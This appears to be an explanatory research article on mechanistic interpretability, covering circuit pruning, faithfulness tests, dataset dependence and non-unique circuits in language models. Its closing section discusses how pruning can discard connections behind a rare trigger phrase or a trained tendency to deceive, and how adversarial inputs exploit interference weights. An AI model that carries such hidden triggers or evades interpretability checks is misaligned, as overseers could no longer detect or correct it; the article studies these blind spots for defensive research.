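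Drori's experiments also differ from those by Gao and colleagues in ways that may matter. His models had two layers, and his tasks were in English instead of code. He replaced removed activations with zeros rather than their means because this usually gave smaller circuits. He now thinks means might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter on the post wrote that in their own experiments, zeros generally gave larger circuits than means.

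The evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones comes from this kind of pruning, so a better algorithm could change that finding. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with an algorithm that produces faithful circuits. That requires a good measure of faithfulness, which he doesn't have. He tried counting how many of the model's 20 most important nodes were in the circuit, ranking nodes by how much the loss rose when each was ablated. Every circuit scored badly, but many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no obvious meaning. He suspects that they only keep activations in a normal range, so their absence may not make an explanation wrong.

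### Putting removed parts back

In the comments on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposed a stricter test. It switches off random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, as in SPD, or searches for the subset whose removal does the most damage, as in VPD. When all the outside parts are switched off at once, the search can choose them so that the errors from removing them cancel and leave the desired answer. The circuit then works only if all those parts are off together.

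This matches the definition of mechanistic faithfulness that Bushnaq and colleagues use for VPD, which says that every set of parts that includes the important ones should produce the original output. If a circuit leaves out 30 parts, they can be switched off in about a billion different combinations, and the usual test checks only one of them.

The nonsense circuit would probably fail such a test. Putting back some of the original nodes would restore signals for ordinary words, and "is" and "when" would no longer be the top predictions. The commenter also thinks that with this method, researchers would not have to freeze layer normalisation. A circuit that depended on a small residual stream would give different answers once other parts were active again.

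The adversary needs restrictions, however, because it can also break a good circuit by exploiting noise. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant nodes each randomly raise or lower an output by 0.01 on every prompt. An adversary that can choose new nodes for each prompt can remove all those that raise the output, which moves it by about 5. The commenter's team therefore makes the adversary choose one scheme for a whole batch, which sets whether it removes each node on prompts where the circuit doesn't keep that node. With a batch of 100 prompts, a node's random contributions mostly average out, and the worst scheme moves the average output by only about 0.4.

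Even a restricted adversary might miss the IOI circuits that followed the wrong rule. On opposite-gender prompts, the parts of the model that follow the right rule also favour the correct pronoun, so putting them back would do little harm to the circuit's performance. The adversarial test can detect a circuit that depends on other parts being absent, but telling the rules apart still requires prompts on which they give different answers. Drori did not test his circuits this way.

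### Interactions between parts of the input

In *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different method to compare networks before and after pruning. They also measure interactions, but by "interaction" they mean the joint effect of several parts of an input, such as words or image patches, on the output. A weight or an edge between two attention heads is not an interaction in this sense.

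They begin with the network's score for the correct answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. They then hide different parts of the input and fit a sum of effects that reproduces the score each time:

score ≈ *b* + Σ *I*(*S*) [every part of *S* is visible] + Σ *J*(*S*) [at least one part of *S* is visible].

Each bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. *S* is a set of input parts, and the number of parts in it is the interaction's order. *I*(*S*) is the strength of an AND interaction, and *J*(*S*) is that of an OR interaction. In one prompt about electromagnetism, the words "create", "magnetic" and "around" form an interaction that adds 1.88 to the score for "conductors". Describing the network's response to one input typically takes 50 to 150 interactions.

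Li and colleagues pruned two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, in steps and recalculated the interactions. They counted an interaction as preserved if it was still present with the same sign. The percentages in the table are shares of total strength, and low-order interactions involve one to three parts.

| Weights pruned, ResNet-56 | Weights pruned, VGG-19 | Accuracy | Low-order preserved | High-order preserved |
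|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14.6% | Up to 59.8% | About 92% | 82% | 30% |
| Up to 39.7% | Up to 77.4% | Falls to about 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Up to 50.2% | Up to 99.2% | About 10% | 10% | 1% |

Early pruning mainly removed high-order interactions, whose positive and negative effects almost cancelled. Accuracy fell to chance when the low-order interactions disappeared. Low-order interactions were also more likely to appear in a second network trained on the test images, so Li and colleagues regard them as the ones that generalise. They report similar results for twelve networks, including four language models, and conclude that losing low-order interactions causes the drop in performance.

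The evidence for that cause is weaker than the evidence for the association, because part of the pattern follows from the definitions. The effects must add up to the network's score, so if pruning hardly changes the score, the effects it removes must nearly cancel, unless new ones replace them. Once accuracy falls to chance, most of the effects that favoured the right answer must be gone. The definitions don't explain why low-order interactions survive early pruning better than high-order ones, and Li and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof of why this happens.

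The pruned classifiers in the first row were as accurate as before, but most of their high-order interactions had disappeared or changed sign, so they responded differently to partly hidden images. The preserved interactions may also have changed in size, since one that shrinks from 2 to 0.1 still counts as preserved. However, this method compares only outputs, so it cannot identify the computation that produced them. For example, the two-step version of the XOR network and the lookup table have exactly the same interactions if hiding an input means setting it to −1.

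## How the result depends on the dataset, and whether it is unique

Many of Drori's IOI circuits followed the wrong rule because both rules gave the right answer on every prompt he used for pruning. Pruning scores in general have this weakness because each score is an average over a chosen dataset, and an interaction can look useless because it matters on few of those inputs.

### Interactions needed once in a million tokens

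If an interaction lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a million and has no effect elsewhere, its helpfulness is 2 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.000002 nats per token. But where it does help, removing it divides the probability of the correct token by e², about 7.4, so a probability of 0.8 falls to 0.11.

Many pruning thresholds are far above 0.000002 nats. The lowest ACDC threshold chosen in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* was about 0.00025 nats, 125 times higher. ACDC measures effects on task prompts, not on general text, so a rare interaction survives only if the task data use it often.

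The cutoff was lower for the one-layer language model. At 15% density, Turner and colleagues removed only weights with an effectiveness below 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats, so this interaction would probably have survived. The amount of text was a tighter limit than the cutoff. They scored weights on about 537 million tokens, and an interaction needed once in a billion tokens has a 58% chance of never appearing in a sample that size. Its score would then be zero, the same as that of a weight with no effect.

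The average loss barely changes when pruning removes interactions that are needed only in rare contexts. Removing 1,000 interactions, each needed in a different one-in-a-million context, would raise the loss by about 0.002 nats, compared with the 0.011 nats added by pruning the one-layer model to 30% density.

A different dataset can reverse the result. On a dataset where every prompt needs the interaction, its helpfulness is 2 nats, a million times higher, although the weight is the same. Researchers can collect such prompts for a behaviour they already know about, but not for one they have never seen.

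### Circuits tested on other versions of a task

Most circuit studies use narrow datasets, where rare cases are less of a problem. But a model may handle even similar prompts in different ways, and averaging edge scores across them still produces a single circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed this with a deliberate mixture. Half the prompts were additions and half were entity-binding problems, in which the model might be told that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, then asked what box D contains. They ranked the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG and kept the top 5%.

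The circuit found on additions had a faithfulness of 0.92 on additions and −0.17 on entity binding. The circuit found on entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on additions. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70, so its scores gave no sign that it combined two mechanisms. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both.

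They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content, and found a separate circuit for each version from 600 prompts. If *f*(*C*, *D*) is the faithfulness of circuit *C* on data *D*, the shortfall of circuit *i* on version *j* is

*f*(*C*ⱼ, *D*ⱼ) − *f*(*C*ᵢ, *D*ⱼ).

They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall was larger than the noise they estimated by resampling the test prompts. The table covers GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

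| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of versions | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some transfer failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item. In Llama, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two did not handle sums of three. One-way transfer like this is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap.

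The problem is less general than it appears from the totals, because entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs and repeated sequences had no failures. A transfer also counts as failed whenever the shortfall is larger than noise, so some of the failing circuits may still work fairly well.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits. In the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction, this grouping put 87% to 100% of the prompts in groups dominated by one version, although they had given the algorithm the number of versions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

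Wording had an even clearer effect in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. In GPT-2 Small, circuits for choosing between singular and plural verbs fell into two groups that depended on the sentence template and shared almost no edges. This matters when a circuit is used to control a model. In one case, an intervention based on another prompt's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but made the model favour singular ones. Because a task can have countless templates, the paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Weight-sparse models did not clearly help, since circuits in sparser models shared more edges across different tasks as well as across different templates.

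However, circuits with different edges can still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept one copying task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. It compared 75 ACDC circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, only slightly less than the 38.5% overlap between circuits from repeated samples of the same band. Most of the difference between circuits therefore did not reflect specialisation by frequency.

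The edges found for only one band also helped on the others. Adding them to the edges common to all bands improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. The same tests can detect specialisation, since they found a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules. Rai and colleagues changed the wording or difficulty of their tasks, which, unlike using rarer tokens, may require different mechanisms.

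### Circuits for a single prompt

Wu and Barez avoid averaging over different prompts by looking for a query circuit, which explains the model's answer to one prompt. If the model uses an interaction to answer that prompt, the interaction counts in full, even if it matters only once in a million tokens. The circuit also explains an answer that someone may want to understand, such as a response to a medical question.

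The disadvantage of scoring edges on a single prompt is noise, because an edge can get a high score by accident that averaging over many prompts would bring down. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, circuits scored on single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on those prompts, while a circuit scored on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its performance on the dataset. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.2-1B needed about 200,000 edges, over half of the model, to reach a faithfulness of 0.6.

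To reduce the noise, Wu and Barez had another language model rephrase each question nine times. They found one circuit for each of the ten wordings and kept the one that best reproduced the model's answer to the original question. The circuits chosen this way reached the same faithfulness with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. Averaging the scores over the ten wordings did no better than using the original alone, perhaps because it lowered the scores of edges that mattered only for the original.

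If the best of ten circuits is chosen on the prompt it is supposed to explain, it may match the answer by luck. If each circuit had an independent 10% chance of an accidental match, at least one of the ten would match 65% of the time. The overlap between circuits suggests that luck is not the whole explanation. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared 500-edge circuits from the different versions and found 66 edges in all of them, whereas two random circuits of that size would share about eight.

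They also tested GPT-2 Small on 32 prompts where it showed strong gender bias. Removing gender-related features found through the most faithful circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the least faithful ones. The difference per removed feature was even larger, so the number of features removed does not fully explain the larger reduction.

A query circuit explains only how the model handles one prompt. To learn whether the model generally handles some kind of question this way, researchers would have to compare many query circuits, and they would again have to decide which prompts belong together.

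### Different circuits that pass the same test

Even with the dataset fixed, several circuits may do equally well. Let *F* be a faithfulness score, measured with one ablation method on one dataset. Two circuits *A* and *B* are equally faithful within a tolerance ε if

|*F*(*A*) − *F*(*B*)| ≤ ε.

The edge overlap of two circuits *A* and *B* is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 overlap by 50/150, or 33%. If a task had only one good circuit, circuits with similarly high scores should overlap almost completely.

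*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for counterexamples to uniqueness. After DiscoGP found one circuit, the next search penalized every edge reused from it. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both predicted the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, so the measured overlap is low but about twice what chance would give, although the paper describes it as close to chance.

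Even without the penalty, 20 runs from different random starting points produced circuits that averaged 99.95% accuracy and had only 20 edges in common, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. The number of common edges cannot rise as more runs are added, so a small common set is partly inevitable. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. The common edges also matter, since a set of 11 edges obtained by intersecting circuits was over 90% accurate by itself.

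Three of those edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a path from the input through the first MLP layer to the value input of one late attention head, and from there to the output. The head has no query or key inputs, so its attention can't depend on the names. It may lower the score of every name it receives, which would lower the wrong name's score more because that name appears twice in an IOI prompt. If so, this circuit counts names and does none of the more elaborate matching that researchers have described in the full model.

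The full model stayed at least 99.8% accurate when any one of the three edges was removed, so no single edge is essential to it. With all three removed, DiscoGP could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on all IOI prompts together, but it succeeded when the prompts were split by which of the two names came first. This is weaker evidence of an alternative mechanism than it seems, because the right name is always in the same position within each half, so a circuit could succeed by always choosing the first name or always choosing the second.

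Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time when run alone. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

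They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places where the network might implement it. They counted a match as perfect if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, but it didn't single out one explanation either.

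As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less unused capacity.

XOR has only four basic inputs, so apart from a little random noise, a circuit passes by getting four yes-or-no answers right. Some of the 85 circuits may be the same smaller circuit with different idle parts added. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The part they searched had only a few neurons in each layer, so this is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests that realistic data don't remove the problem.

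### Redundant mechanisms or a weak test

These results could mean that the network contains several mechanisms that can each do the task. They could also mean that it has only one, and the test is too weak to reject circuits that contain only part of that mechanism or work differently.

Whether a circuit is unique can depend on the test it has to pass. Suppose 20 edges each add 0.1 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, so the full model's lead is 2. If a circuit passes whenever its lead is at least 0.5, any five edges are enough. There are 15,504 ways to choose five, and each shares no edges with 3,003 of the others. If the circuit instead has to reproduce the lead of 2, only the full set of 20 passes.

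*All Circuits Lead to Rome* makes a similar argument mathematically. When many edges make small contributions, many different subsets add up to nearly the same total, and the small differences don't change the answer as long as the right name leads by a large enough margin. The paper concludes that many competing mechanisms support a task. But in the example, it seems at least as natural to describe the 20 edges as one distributed mechanism, with each search picking a few of those edges.

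Making the test stricter makes circuits more alike. On IOI, the lowest overlap between any two Edge Pruning circuits rose from 6.4% when they only had to favour the right answer to 34% when they had to match the model's whole output distribution, measured by KL divergence. On docstring completion, it rose from 10.9% to 34.4%. So part of the variety comes from a weak test, and the rest could come from real redundancy or from a test that is still too weak.

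Some redundancy is real, since backup heads take over when researchers ablate the usual ones. The evaluation method can also hide differences between circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared keeping only a circuit's chosen edges with keeping every outgoing edge of each component it used. Keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit could appear to work because of edges that were not in it.

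Some of the variety also comes from sampling. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that an edge's importance varies between prompts even with exact patching. A slightly different dataset can swap two edges that are close to the cutoff. The usual measures of overlap penalize this swap as much as losing the most important edge, so the paper suggests that weighting edges by importance might reveal a stable core. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reduced the effect of resampling with a version of the EAP-IG score that multiplies each gradient by the change in activation over the same step instead of by the average change.

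*Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component of an image classifier only if the search selects it reliably after random deletions from the data. Across 40 random seeds and 100 image categories, the resulting circuits overlapped by 97.3% on average. This solves a practical problem, since two researchers with the same data should get the same circuit. But it doesn't show that the circuit is unique, because a different set of components might score just as well and never be selected.

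The circuit found still depends on analytic choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices such as the ablation method, the objective and the size threshold, in one model on one task. The circuits changed, but less than random circuits of the same size did (instability scores of 0.27 versus 0.42). Circuits found this way carry information about the model, but this doesn't justify calling any one of them *the* circuit for a task.

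Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not always be necessary. If an explanation is only meant to predict or control behaviour, several can be useful. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more when someone wants to know which steps a model took, for instance to check that it didn't use forbidden information. Finding a circuit that doesn't use the information isn't enough if another, equally faithful circuit does.

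A practical response is to run the search several times and report how often each edge appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping the edges most runs selected raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In the 20-edge example, repeated searches would eventually find every edge, but each would appear in only about a quarter of the runs, so a majority vote would discard all 20. The frequencies are therefore more informative than the vote.

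### Whether discarded interactions matter for safety

Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, though they are not fully convinced. They suspect this question may determine whether researchers can ever analyse a model's weights as a whole, instead of one prompt at a time.

The argument for ignoring these weights is that they are only a side effect of superposition. If training gives a model a goal or a tendency to deceive, the connections responsible should mostly be ones that helped reduce the training loss.

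That argument applies to true interference, but a pruning threshold also removes connections that are useful in very rare situations. Suppose a model behaves differently after a phrase that appears once in a billion tokens. The connections that recognise the phrase may be there because training rewarded them, yet they could still score zero on ordinary text. They might be among the most important connections in the model for safety.

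Adversarial examples are a problem even for true interference, because an attacker can choose inputs unlike anything in the dataset. Suppose a feature fires when its input exceeds 1, and 1,000 other features have unwanted weights into it, half of them 0.02 and half −0.02. If each active feature has a strength of 1 and ordinary text activates 50 of them at a time, their contributions mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.14 in either direction. Removing any one weight has almost no effect. But an input that activates 60 features with positive weights and none with negative ones produces a total of 1.2, so the feature fires, which it would not do if these weights were removed.

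Whether this counts as an alignment problem depends partly on definitions. An attack that works through interference may reveal nothing about a model's goals, but it can still make the model do something dangerous. Olah and colleagues want to separate interference from the real weights, so that researchers can leave it out when they analyze what the model learned in training and bring it back when they study attacks.

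For that second purpose, researchers could compute effectiveness on successful attacks instead of ordinary text. Weights that had little effect on ordinary text might then rank near the top. But the scores would cover only known attacks, and a new attack could use a different combination of weights.
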